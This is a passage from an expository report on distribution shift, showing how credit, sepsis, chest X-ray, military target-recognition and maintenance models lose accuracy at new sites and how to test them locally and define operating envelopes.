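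*Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (Raman, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from JPMorgan's AI research group, lists activity on other platforms, delayed reports and outside relationships among the things that financial records omit. The paper argues that a model should infer a customer's hidden circumstances without treating those inferences as certain. In a market with low credit bureau coverage, that would mean estimating a wider range of risk for people with clean records.

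The legal system affects what a default costs. A lender's expected loss is the probability of default times the share of the loan it fails to recover. With a 4% probability of default, a lender that loses 40% of each defaulted loan expects to lose 1.6 for every 100 lent. If slow courts raise the unrecovered share to 75%, it expects to lose 3.0, even with the same output from the default model. Slow courts can also cause concept shift by weakening borrowers' reason to pay. Lenders may respond by accepting only applicants with good collateral, which changes P(X) among the borrowers whose outcomes a model can learn from.

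### Moving credit and return models between countries

Banks seldom publish results from moving a credit model to another country, so there is little evidence on how much accuracy such models lose. Raman and colleagues set out a research agenda and report no experiments. Lenders can at least convert the inputs. Since 2019 American Express has used a service from Nova Credit that puts newcomers' foreign credit reports into an American format. But people who emigrate differ from those who stay, so a model's success with newcomers would not show that it works in their home country.

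Models that predict share returns have a mixed record across markets. Shares that are cheap relative to company profits or assets have historically tended to do better in both developed and emerging markets, so a model that relies on this pattern may transfer. Momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, has been strong in the United States and much of Europe but weak in Japan and mainland China. Market maturity can't fully explain this difference, since Japan's market is mature.

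In China, a legal rule also changed the meaning of an input. For years, the regulator tightly limited new stock market listings, and private companies sometimes avoided the queue by taking over a small listed company. The price of a small listed company therefore partly reflected the value of its listing. This is a case of concept shift, because a model trained on American data would not have learned this link between a company's size and the value of its listing.

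Low liquidity, meaning that few people trade a share, causes a distortion in inputs that is easier to correct. *Beta* measures how far a share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. Suppose a share's true beta is 1 but it trades only every fifth day. Its recorded price stays flat for four days, then reflects all five days' news at once. Only one-fifth of its response falls on the same day as the market movement that caused it, so its beta calculated from daily prices is about 0.2. A model would therefore treat an ordinary share as a very safe one. This is measurement shift, and calculating beta from monthly returns removes most of it. Trading costs remain, and they may cancel out the profit from a correct prediction.

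### Digital maturity in health systems

Hospitals differ in how much care they record electronically, much as countries differ in their credit records. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model calculated a score every 20 minutes from the electronic record. If nurses write vital signs on paper and type them in at the end of a shift, the model uses outdated values for hours. The patient's condition is the same as it would be in a hospital with automatic monitors, so this is again measurement shift. The shift may not appear in a test on past data if the software stores when each value was measured but not when it was entered.

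A hospital that has recently switched to digital records also has short patient histories. An empty list of past illnesses can mean that the patient was healthy or that the hospital hasn't transferred the old paper notes. As with a clean credit record, the same empty list therefore carries a different risk there than at a hospital with longer digital records.

### One sepsis model in nine hospitals

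One model can perform very differently across hospitals, even when they use the same record system. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction* (2023), a research letter, examined Epic's first sepsis model in more than 800,000 encounters at nine networked US hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a summary from IHPI, a University of Michigan research institute. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained figures for each hospital from the letter's research team and report them in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

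| Hospital | Encounters | Sepsis incidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 172,929 | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 34,065 | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 40,571 | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 33,958 | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 54,206 | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 64,154 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 74,963 | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 233,875 | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 97,996 | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model ranked patients only slightly better than chance at hospitals A and B, which together account for about 40% of the encounters. But the link with sepsis incidence depends heavily on the hospitals at the two ends of the table. Among the five in the middle, the model did better at the three with the most sepsis. Nine hospitals are also too few to separate the effect of sepsis incidence from that of cancer or multiple illness.

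A higher incidence alone can't explain the result, because pure label shift leaves AUROC unchanged. The letter suggests that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. A cancer patient, for example, can have a fast pulse and an abnormal white cell count without having sepsis. In that case, the inputs from patients *without* sepsis differ between hospitals, so P(X|Y) changes. This is a mixture of covariate and concept shift, and adjusting for the sepsis rate would not correct it.

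A second Epic product, the Deterioration Index, shows the same pattern more clearly. It predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. Patel and colleagues report its results for surgical patients at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. AUROC fell fairly steadily as the share of patients who went to intensive care rose, from 0.85 at the hospital where 1.3% did to 0.72 at the one where 5.5% did. All the patients were surgical, so the broad type of patient does not explain the gap.

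Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model, from three sites. Patel and colleagues' pooled estimate across 11 sites is 0.65. The second version did better in the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It is hard to say how much the gap between hospitals has narrowed, because the studies cover different hospitals and, as Dutta and colleagues showed, the definition of sepsis also affects AUROC.

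### Wards within one hospital

Hospitals sort patients into wards by how ill they are and what is wrong with them, so case mix differs between wards by design. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) examined 203,755 patients at Son Llàtzer hospital in Palma de Mallorca. Specialists had confirmed each of the 11,864 sepsis episodes at the time. For each of nine services, the team tested which of 61 measurements differed between patients with and without sepsis. They found that 58 differed in the emergency department and only 23 in intensive care.

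Lactate was the only measurement that distinguished sepsis in all nine services. C-reactive protein, a common blood marker of inflammation, did not do so on the infectious diseases ward, probably because many patients there have inflammation anyway. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, did not distinguish sepsis in the hospital's pooled data but did in eight of the nine services, so a developer who chose inputs from the pooled data could have discarded it.

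The counts probably exaggerate the contrast between services, because statistical tests detect fewer differences in smaller samples and a service needed only 90 sepsis episodes to be included. The team's own model, BIAlert, provides more direct evidence. Its AUROC was 0.975 in the emergency department, 0.945 on surgical wards, 0.880 on other medical wards and 0.857 in intensive care. The AUROC of qSOFA, a simple bedside score, fell from 0.631 in the emergency department to 0.459 in intensive care, which is no better than chance.

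BIAlert outperformed the simple scores everywhere, and Borges-Sa and colleagues take its results as a sign of robustness. However, its training data came from the whole hospital, so no ward was new to it. A hospital that buys a model built only on emergency patients should expect a larger drop in performance when it uses the model in intensive care.

### A test order is an input

Doctors tend to order a test when they are worried, so the order itself is evidence about the patient's condition, whatever the result. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the first Epic sepsis model relied on such evidence. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff already suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of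 the stays with sepsis, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model ranked patients no better than chance before staff had acted. Part of the fall in performance could be due to the shorter record at that point, which gives any model less to use. But AUROC also varied with the type of order. It was 0.61 for predictions made before fluids were ordered and 0.53 for those made before blood cultures, which doctors order when they suspect an infection. According to Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the team suspects that the model's data encode clinicians' own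 suspicions.

A model that relies on test orders is vulnerable to differences in hospitals' ordering habits. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis. The first orders lactate tests for 100 patients, 40 of whom have sepsis. The second orders them for everyone with a fever, a total of 300 patients, 45 of whom have sepsis. Patients with a test order therefore have a 40% risk of sepsis at the first hospital and a 15% risk at the second, although the two patient populations are the same.

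Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) name and formally define this problem in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. Let X be everything that staff could measure about a patient and X* the part they do measure. Let O record which tests they ran and E the time since the last tests. In *clinical presence shift*, P(E,O) changes while P(X) and P(Y|X,E,O) stay the same. This changes both P(X*) and P(Y|X*), so a model that receives only X* is subject to covariate shift and concept shift at the same time.

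One possible remedy is to hide the pattern of medical testing from the model. Jeanselme and colleagues tested this idea with intensive care records from one Boston hospital, where weekend patients with good outcomes had fewer tests than similar weekday patients. They trained some models to predict survival from weekday admissions and others from weekend admissions, then evaluated both on the same weekend patients. They used the C-index, a measure similar to AUROC for survival times.

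From weekdays to weekends, performance fell by 0.016 for a model that ignored the timing and choice of tests. It fell by 0.011 for a model that received them as extra inputs, and by the same amount for the team's own model, which also learned to predict which tests would come next and when. The standard deviations were about 0.01, so these differences are too small to rank the methods, but they count against the assumption that a model transfers better if developers remove the testing pattern. Switching from weekdays to weekends is also a much milder change than moving to a hospital with different doctors and a different laboratory.

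### X-ray models that recognise the hospital

Differences in equipment and case mix can combine to make a model look better than it is. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) made this problem well known for chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a healthcare network in Indiana. A neural network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

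Telling the hospitals apart helped in predicting pneumonia, because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed it and only 1.2% of the NIH's did. Ranking the two hospitals' combined images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. It scored 0.815 in Indiana, so it seems to have detected pneumonia about as well there as in the hospitals whose images it was trained on. The figure of 0.931 was too high because the network could raise its score on the combined images by telling the two hospitals apart, which was easy.

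Zech and colleagues checked this explanation with training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When prevalence differed roughly tenfold between the two hospitals, the model performed better on new images from those hospitals but not on images from Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia images, so small effects there could have gone unnoticed.

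Later work suggests that a network's ability to recognise a site is less alarming in itself than it first seemed. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site of a brain scan can be predicted from a network's output even before pretraining, so this ability doesn't prove that the network learned a shortcut. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) studied 460 liver scans from three scanners, on which the share of patients with cirrhosis ranged from 38% to 61%. The scanner could be identified from every image representation they tested, but the strength of that signal did not predict how well a model worked on a scanner absent from its training data. Statistically adjusting the features did not remove the signal.

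In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. For one network, average AUROC fell from 0.857 on the NIH data to 0.824 at Stanford, but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The two NIH figures differ because each comparison covers only the findings labelled at both sites. The rise in Hanoi may come from better labels, since five radiologists agreed on each Vietnamese label, whereas software extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

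With the NIH's alert thresholds, however, the same network's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked the images well, with an AUROC above 0.82. Sensitivity for other findings rose, so moving all the thresholds in one direction would not have fixed this. Many of Stanford's images were taken from front to back, which hospitals often do when patients are too ill to stand, whereas most of the NIH's were taken from back to front. A difference like this combines covariate shift, because the patients are sicker, with measurement shift, because the heart looks larger in front-to-back images.

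### Bank portfolios and product policy

One bank's loan portfolios can differ as much as one hospital's wards. A mortgage customer has usually shown proof of income and put up a house as security, while a store card customer may have filled in a short form at a till. The bank sees monthly income and spending for customers whose salary accounts it holds, but only card payments for those who have just a card.

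Product policy can change an input when nothing about the customer has changed. Many card models use the share of the credit limit that a customer has borrowed. Someone who owes 900 on a limit of 1,000 has used 90%, and if the bank raises the limit to 3,000, the figure drops to 30%. A model trained under the old limits would lower its estimate of the risk although the debt is the same. At first this acts as measurement shift. If the customer then borrows more, the policy has also affected the outcome, and P(Y|X) may change.

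Raman and colleagues make the general point that financial histories reflect a bank's decision rules as well as its customers, so a relationship learned under one policy may fail under another. Differences in staffing can cause the same problem. A team that phones customers a day after a missed payment will probably prevent some defaults that a team with a month's backlog would not. Bank employees' suspicions can also affect the data, as a doctor's worry does in a hospital. If staff ask for extra documents only when an application looks doubtful, those documents become a warning sign, but not in a portfolio where everyone must supply them.

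### Which gaps are closing?

Some of these differences are shrinking quickly. In World Bank surveys, 51% of adults had a financial account in 2011 and 79% had one in 2024. An account produces payment records that a lender can use, though not a history of repaid loans. In 2019 Brazil began to include people in its register of good repayment behaviour unless they opted out, which added tens of millions of records. Credit histories in a new bureau lengthen by at most one year each year, so a bank can work out when their short length will matter less.

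Fewer than one in ten US hospitals had even a basic electronic health record system in 2008. After the government began paying hospitals to adopt these systems, the share rose to more than four in five by 2015.

Legal reforms have had less even results. China extended a simpler listing procedure to all its main stock markets in 2023, which should reduce the extra value of small listed companies. India's 2016 insolvency code now limits cases to 330 days, but they take much longer on average. In Kenya, progress reversed in 2020 when the central bank stopped unregulated digital lenders from sending data to credit bureaus, which made a clean credit record less informative. Informal employment has declined only slowly worldwide.

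As with IFRS 18, improving the data shifts the distribution for any model already in use. When a credit bureau adds millions of good repayment records, an empty file no longer means the same thing, because the people who still have one are no longer typical borrowers.

Differences in case mix between wards and hospitals show no such trend, because health systems create them deliberately. Concentrating cancer patients or major surgery in a few centres can improve care, but also makes those centres less like the hospitals that refer patients to them.

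## Differences between military theatres, sensors and units

Armed forces often have to build a model before they know where they will use it, and they may have no records from that place, whereas hospitals and banks can usually test a model on their own records before they rely on it. Military conditions also change more sharply than a hospital's. For example, the same camera may fly over desert one year and snow the next.

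### What varies

The background of an image varies with terrain and season. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, took much of its early data from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the project, told The Wire China in 2026 that its models did badly in the Philippines because the objects were different and the background was largely green.

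The angle and type of sensor also matter. Reconnaissance drones film the ground from higher up and farther away than small attack drones do, so footage from one may not suit a model for the other, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025). At sea, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with only one camera. These are measurement shifts, because the object stays the same. Unlike a change in lactate units, however, a change from an overhead view to a side view cannot be corrected with a formula, because each view shows surfaces that the other hides.

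Equipment also differs between theatres. A model with labels for only ten types of vehicle will give an eleventh type one of those labels unless its developers have added a way to output "unknown".

Reporting habits affect the labels a model learns from. Maven's team first asked volunteers from the US military services to label footage, and Manson reports that they did so inconsistently. In Ukraine, volunteers still label much of the data but must now follow government standards for tags and categories. Allies' labels can also differ. If one air force records a vehicle as destroyed when a pilot reports a hit, while its partner waits for a second image, the same strike can have two outcomes in the data, much as a late loan can count as a default at one bank but not at another.

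### Standard and extended conditions in radar recognition

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. For decades, researchers who study these images have distinguished *standard operating conditions*, where the test images resemble the training images, from *extended operating conditions*, where something important differs, such as the viewing angle or the version of a vehicle.

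The classic benchmark is MSTAR, a set of American radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the usual split, in which the radar points 17° below the horizontal in the training images and 15° below it in the standard test. Extended tests use angles of up to 45°. The two-degree difference in the standard test is mild, and modern methods reach nearly 99% on it.

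Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *ATRNet-STAR* that most of the public MSTAR images come from one location, so a network can exploit links between vehicle and background. The chest X-ray networks that recognised the hospital could use a similar shortcut. Liu and colleagues tested ten recognition methods on their own dataset, which has 194,324 images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The table gives the best result for each kind of change.

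| What changed | Training images | Test images | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All conditions | All conditions | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | X band | Ku band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radio waves) | One setting | Three other settings | 84.6% |
| Angle at which the radar looks down | 15° | 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| Scene | Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
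| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | One-sixth of the circle | The rest of the circle | 29.0% |

Random guessing among 40 types would be right 2.5% of the time, so the models still did better than chance in every test. Smaller training sets can't explain the large losses, because the tests of polarisation and downward angle used the same number of training images, yet their best results were 84.6% and 43.1%. The loss also grew as test conditions moved further from the training conditions. The best method for new downward angles scored 63.2% at 30° and 21.3% at 60°.

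A buyer could not have used the standard score to choose the best method for unfamiliar conditions. The method that ranked last of the ten in familiar conditions ranked first when the vehicles faced another way, and the top method in familiar conditions scored only 19.5% in new scenes.

Even the extended tests covered a limited range of conditions. Liu and colleagues collected most of their images at night, in light wind and without rain or snow, so the results provide little evidence of performance in bad weather.

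### Regional gaps in satellite images

Functional Map of the World, a 2018 dataset, tests whether a model can recognise 62 kinds of building and land use in satellite images from more than 200 countries. In 2021 the WILDS benchmark adapted it to test distribution shift. Models are trained on older images and tested on newer ones, and their accuracy is reported separately for each continent. Models trained with the standard method classified 53.0% of the newer images correctly overall, but only 32.3% of those from Africa, the worst region.

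Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, report that standard training reaches 67.1% accuracy overall and 47.6% in the worst region. Overall accuracy had therefore risen by 14 points, but the gap between overall and worst-region accuracy had only narrowed from 20.7 points to 19.5. Their best method cut the gap to 10.8 points, with 66.6% overall and 55.8% in the worst region. This method gives the model each image's coordinates through a small network that also learns to predict the continent.

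That method is for regions with too few training images. It assumes that the training data includes some images of every region, but there may be none of a new military theatre.

Two studies show that overall figures can hide differences between regions. Of the images used in *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026), 38.7% came from the Americas, 30.3% from Europe and 2.2% from Oceania. The study examined a technique that gives a set of possible labels instead of one and aims to include the right label 90% of the time. The standard version could meet that target overall and still miss it in the worst region, so a model's estimate of its own uncertainty can also be unreliable in particular regions. *OT on the Map* (2026) compares 25 countries or regions instead of continents, because continents vary so much internally.

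*FOTBCD* (2026), which presents a dataset of building changes in French aerial photographs, argues that more varied training data is a more fundamental remedy for distribution shift than methods for adapting a model. That seems right for satellites, which can photograph almost any country in peacetime. More varied data is less of a remedy for low-flying drones, which would have to enter another state's airspace to film the territory it controls.

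### Maintenance records between units

Militaries also use models to process data unrelated to weapons. The Pentagon now uses the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven, for logistics, force readiness and supply chain data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). In predictive maintenance, a related use, a model estimates when a part will fail based on vibration, temperature and hours of use.

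Units that maintain identical vehicles can produce very different failure records. Suppose two transport units each have 200 lorries, and in each unit 20 alternators will fail within a month unless replaced. The first unit is short of spares and replaces an alternator only when it breaks, so it records 20 failures. The second has plenty of spares, and its mechanics replace 50 alternators that sound worn, including 15 of the 20 that would have failed, so it records five failures.

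The recorded failure rate is 10% in the first unit and 2.5% in the second, although the wear is the same. A model trained on the second unit's records could learn that a noisy alternator is fairly safe, because mechanics removed most of the noisy ones before they broke. The 1997 pneumonia model made the same mistake about patients with asthma. If the first unit adopted the alternator model, it would get too few warnings.

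Some of the variation is easier to remove. A unit short of spares may take a part from another vehicle, and if nobody records the transfer, a worn part can look new in the data. Recording each part's serial number solves this. Recording why a mechanic removed a part, and whether an inspection found a fault, would also help separate real failures from precautionary removals. Differences in dust, salt and spare parts will remain.

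Published data on how well predictive maintenance models transfer between military units are hard to find. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the military services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and did not consistently track its results.

### Why the differences last

Armed forces collect most of their data where they already operate. Maven's founders were thinking of a possible war with China, but they began in the Middle East because American drones were flying there. Planners can prepare for some likely theatres, but not for every place where a war might start. In 2023 the Maven team began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, although Manson reports that accuracy is still lower than users want.

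Secrecy and ownership keep existing data from being combined. When Project Maven began, the team could not make several years of stored drone footage work with current systems. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that many sensors have their own data formats and that approval to share intelligence with allies is slow. Ukraine's partial solution is to let companies train models on its military data, but only on government computers, and take away only the trained model. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports that Ukraine has also opened battlefield data to allies for training. This gives them far more examples, but all from one war, in one climate and against one army's equipment.

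The third cause is an opponent who responds to the model. This produces an *adaptive* shift, one that happens because of the model. Most shifts in hospitals and credit markets are *passive*, meaning that they would have happened without the model. Shifts caused by snow or new accounting rules are examples. Under an adaptive shift, the data that a model f receives in use come from a distribution P_f(X,Y) that depends on f, but a test before deployment can only measure performance on P(X,Y), the distribution without f.

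A good test result is less informative when an opponent can adapt to the model. A passive shift can improve a model's performance, as when one X-ray network ranked images better in Hanoi than in its original setting. An opponent, however, changes behaviour to make the model perform worse, and has more reason to do so the better the model works. A team can photograph snow before the next winter, but it cannot collect examples of a response that nobody has made yet. Exercises in which some soldiers play the opponent are the nearest substitute, but their value depends on how inventive those soldiers are. Fraud is the closest civilian case, since criminals change their methods when a bank starts to block the old ones.

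Russian forces changed the appearance of some vehicles in 2026. An expert quoted in UT Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) expected this to confuse the drones' models only until developers retrained them. Retraining also has limited value, because the opponent can change the vehicles' appearance again.

### Published results from fielded systems

Journalists have published several accuracy figures for Project Maven. The first figure in the table comes from *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. The next two come from her interview with The Wire China. The last two are Bloomberg figures that the Kyiv Independent repeated in April 2024.

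| Conditions | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Early operations | More than half of detections wrong |
| Philippines, with models that worked in desert | Accuracy of 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, before retraining | Detection scores of 10% to 30% |
| Tanks, in various kinds of imagery | About 60% identified, against 84% for soldiers |
| Tanks in snow | 30% identified |

These figures all suggest that performance drops sharply in unfamiliar conditions, but they don't allow a precise estimate. The first appears to measure the share of alerts that are correct, and the last two the share of tanks that the system identifies, so they are not directly comparable. The reports do not give the number of images, the alert threshold or the exact test. All five figures also seem to come from Manson, who wrote about Maven for Bloomberg before her book, so they don't independently confirm one another. The comparison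 with soldiers needs particular care because she also reports that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms, partly for lack of a human baseline.

Retraining helped in Ukraine, though training a model can be the quick part of an update. In Bateman and Manson's podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), Manson describes American officers asking companies for better algorithms and getting them retrained overnight. But the team first had to collect new satellite images, and she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Kraus dates the system's frequent use in support of Ukraine to May 2022, about three months after the invasion began.

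The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose deputy commander gave Maven a "C", used the system to support Ukraine and tests it every 90 days against a baseline from 2020. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, a report on a 2024 conference, describes staff standing over analysts as they confirm or reject the system's labels. This check can find false alarms, but it will miss any tank that neither the system nor the analyst noticed. With 90 days between tests, the corps could also use a model on snow-covered ground for most of a winter before testing it again.

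Ukrainian developers retrain models for particular sectors of the front, drone types and cameras. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says they prefer small models partly because these are quick to retrain. It stresses the need for continual new data but gives no typical interval between updates.

CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. According to Breaking Defense, a person still chooses the target and the software guides only the final approach, so the gain comes largely from coping with radio jamming and unskilled pilots. The success rate therefore does not measure how accurately the software recognises targets.

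The public evidence on fielded systems is thin. Maven's budget is secret, and the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that its Avengers system spots 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, but it declined to give information about the system for a December 2024 Reuters report, which ThePrint republished. A count of detections without the number of false alarms or missed objects does not measure accuracy. Secrecy is justified because a list of the conditions in which a model fails would help an opponent, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how reliable any of these systems is today.

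US defence agencies are still working out how to test AI models. In 2024, seven years after Maven began, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite intelligence, launched a pilot programme to accredit computer vision models (DefenseScoop, *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, 2024). MeriTalk called it the agency's first attempt at common criteria for accuracy and reliability. The Pentagon's office for developmental testing says in *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools it needs are "still emerging".

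### The operating envelope

A force that cannot test a model everywhere can at least record the conditions in which it has tested it, in a written statement called an *operating envelope*. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its *operational design domain*, which can be wider than the envelope if testing is incomplete. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* warns that safety guarantees no longer hold outside the domain, and that a model can also have gaps within the domain where training examples were scarce.

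According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, British defence policy requires each AI system to have a defined domain and to be tested throughout that domain, at its boundaries and on inputs beyond it. Tests beyond the boundaries show whether performance falls gradually or suddenly.

In an invented example, a search-and-rescue drone uses a model to mark possible people in its video. In test flights, the model finds 90 of 100 volunteers on open ground but 8 of 20 under trees. The pooled rate of 82% (98 of 120) would be wrong for both settings, so the team excludes trees from the model's operating envelope and states a detection rate of 90% for open ground.

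| Condition | Tested range | How the crew checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Grass and moorland, without trees or snow | Map and video |
| Height | 40 to 80 metres above ground | Altimeter |
| Camera angle | Within 30° of straight down | Reading from the camera mount |
| Air temperature | −5°C to 20°C | Weather station |
| Weather | No rain or fog | Forecast and video |
| Missing person | Adult in the open | Description from family or friends |

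The ranges do not guarantee that the drone was tested in every combination of conditions. If all the flights at −5°C took place at a height of 40 metres, the envelope should list the combination of −5°C and 80 metres as untested.

The envelope matters most when the drone finds nothing. Suppose the search coordinators think there is a 40% chance that a missing walker is in a certain sector. The drone covers the whole sector and marks nobody. With a detection rate of 90%, the chance that the walker is there falls to

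(0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6) = 0.04 / 0.64, or about 6%.

Searching elsewhere would then make sense. But suppose that snow had settled before the flight and that the model finds only 30% of people in snow. The same empty result would leave a chance of 0.28 / 0.88, or about 32%, that the walker was in the sector, and coordinators who relied on the tested rate would still abandon it.

If the drone leaves the envelope, what the crew should do depends on whether the drone can get back in. If it drifts upward to 95 metres, the pilot can descend and fly that strip again. If snow begins to settle, the crew notes the time and position, and only areas finished before then count as searched. The drone can keep flying, because a person can check anything the model marks. But a lack of marks is no longer evidence that nobody is there, so a crew member watches the video directly and the coordinators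 send a ground team.

The envelope should specify who makes these decisions, so the crew does not have to work that out during a search. It also needs a rule for conditions nobody listed, such as smoke from a moorland fire. Out-of-distribution detection can flag some of these conditions, but the crew must be allowed to declare the drone outside its envelope without waiting for an alarm.

The team should add snow to the operating envelope only after flying the drone over volunteers in snow and counting how many the model missed. A successful rescue in snow is not enough, because it doesn't show how often the model would miss people.

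## Testing a model at a new site before it is used

A hospital or bank with its own records can measure how well a model works there before anyone relies on it. In this *local validation*, the team maps the model's inputs to local data, settles on a definition of the outcome and runs the model without showing staff the results. It then measures performance, sets an alert threshold, checks subgroups and decides whether to use the model.

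Published results can't replace testing at the new site, even when they come from many places. Patel and colleagues pooled 22 studies of prediction tools supplied with Epic's record system, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients.

| Epic tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC elsewhere | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
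| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The deterioration tool's average performance matched Epic's figure, but its performance at any one hospital could have been anywhere from 0.63 to 0.85. Chance explains little of this spread. Unusual patient groups explain some of it, since the 0.63 came from patients with COVID-19 and two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer. A hospital should therefore test a tool on the patients who will receive its predictions.

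### Leave-one-site-out testing

A developer with data from several hospitals can estimate how a model will perform at a new one, but not with the usual random split. In a random split, the developer shuffles all the patients together, trains the model on perhaps 80% of them and tests it on the rest. Both parts then include patients from every hospital, so the test measures performance on new patients from hospitals already in the training data. A model can score well by learning each hospital's equipment and habits, as the chest X-ray networks did.

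Pooling can also hide poor calibration. Suppose three hospitals each supply 1,000 test patients, of whom 20, 50 and 110 have sepsis. A model that predicts 60 cases at each hospital looks well calibrated on the pooled data, because it predicts 180 cases in total and 180 patients have sepsis. But it predicts three times the true number at the first hospital and little more than half at the third.

In *leave-one-site-out testing*, the developer trains the model on all the hospitals except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each hospital. The developer should publish each hospital's results separately, because their spread shows how well or badly the model might perform at a new hospital.

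The developers of ISARIC 4C, a British model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, tested it in eight health regions. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) used the eight results to forecast performance in a new region. The AUROC would probably lie between 0.75 and 0.78. Calibration was much harder to forecast, and the model could noticeably overstate or understate the average risk. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) reports that in London, which the developers had set aside, the AUROC was 0.77 and the average prediction was about right.

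This method tests a model only against the kinds of difference found among the sites that took part. Eight regions of one country have much in common, and a hospital abroad could differ from all of them. An armed force can leave out each past theatre in turn, but if all of them were deserts, it will learn little about how the model performs in snow.

### Preparing the inputs and the outcome

The team first traces each input to its source in the new site's records and checks its code, its unit, how often it is missing and when it reaches the model. The team will catch many errors by working out a few patients' inputs by hand from their charts and comparing them with what the model received.

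Epic advises against using scores from the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model during a patient's first hour in hospital if no blood count is available yet. In their four-system study, Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This removed 9.8% of septic encounters at Emory Healthcare and 30.1% at the University of Michigan. At the threshold they chose, the model caught 60% of the remaining septic patients. If it gives the excluded patients no usable warning, it catches about 42% of all septic patients at Michigan (0.60 × 0.70). Faster blood tests might help the excluded patients more than a better algorithm would.

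The team should also define the outcome in writing before it sees any scores. The definition affects the AUROC, as the Mass General Brigham results showed, and a team that chooses it afterwards may be tempted to pick the one that makes the model look best.

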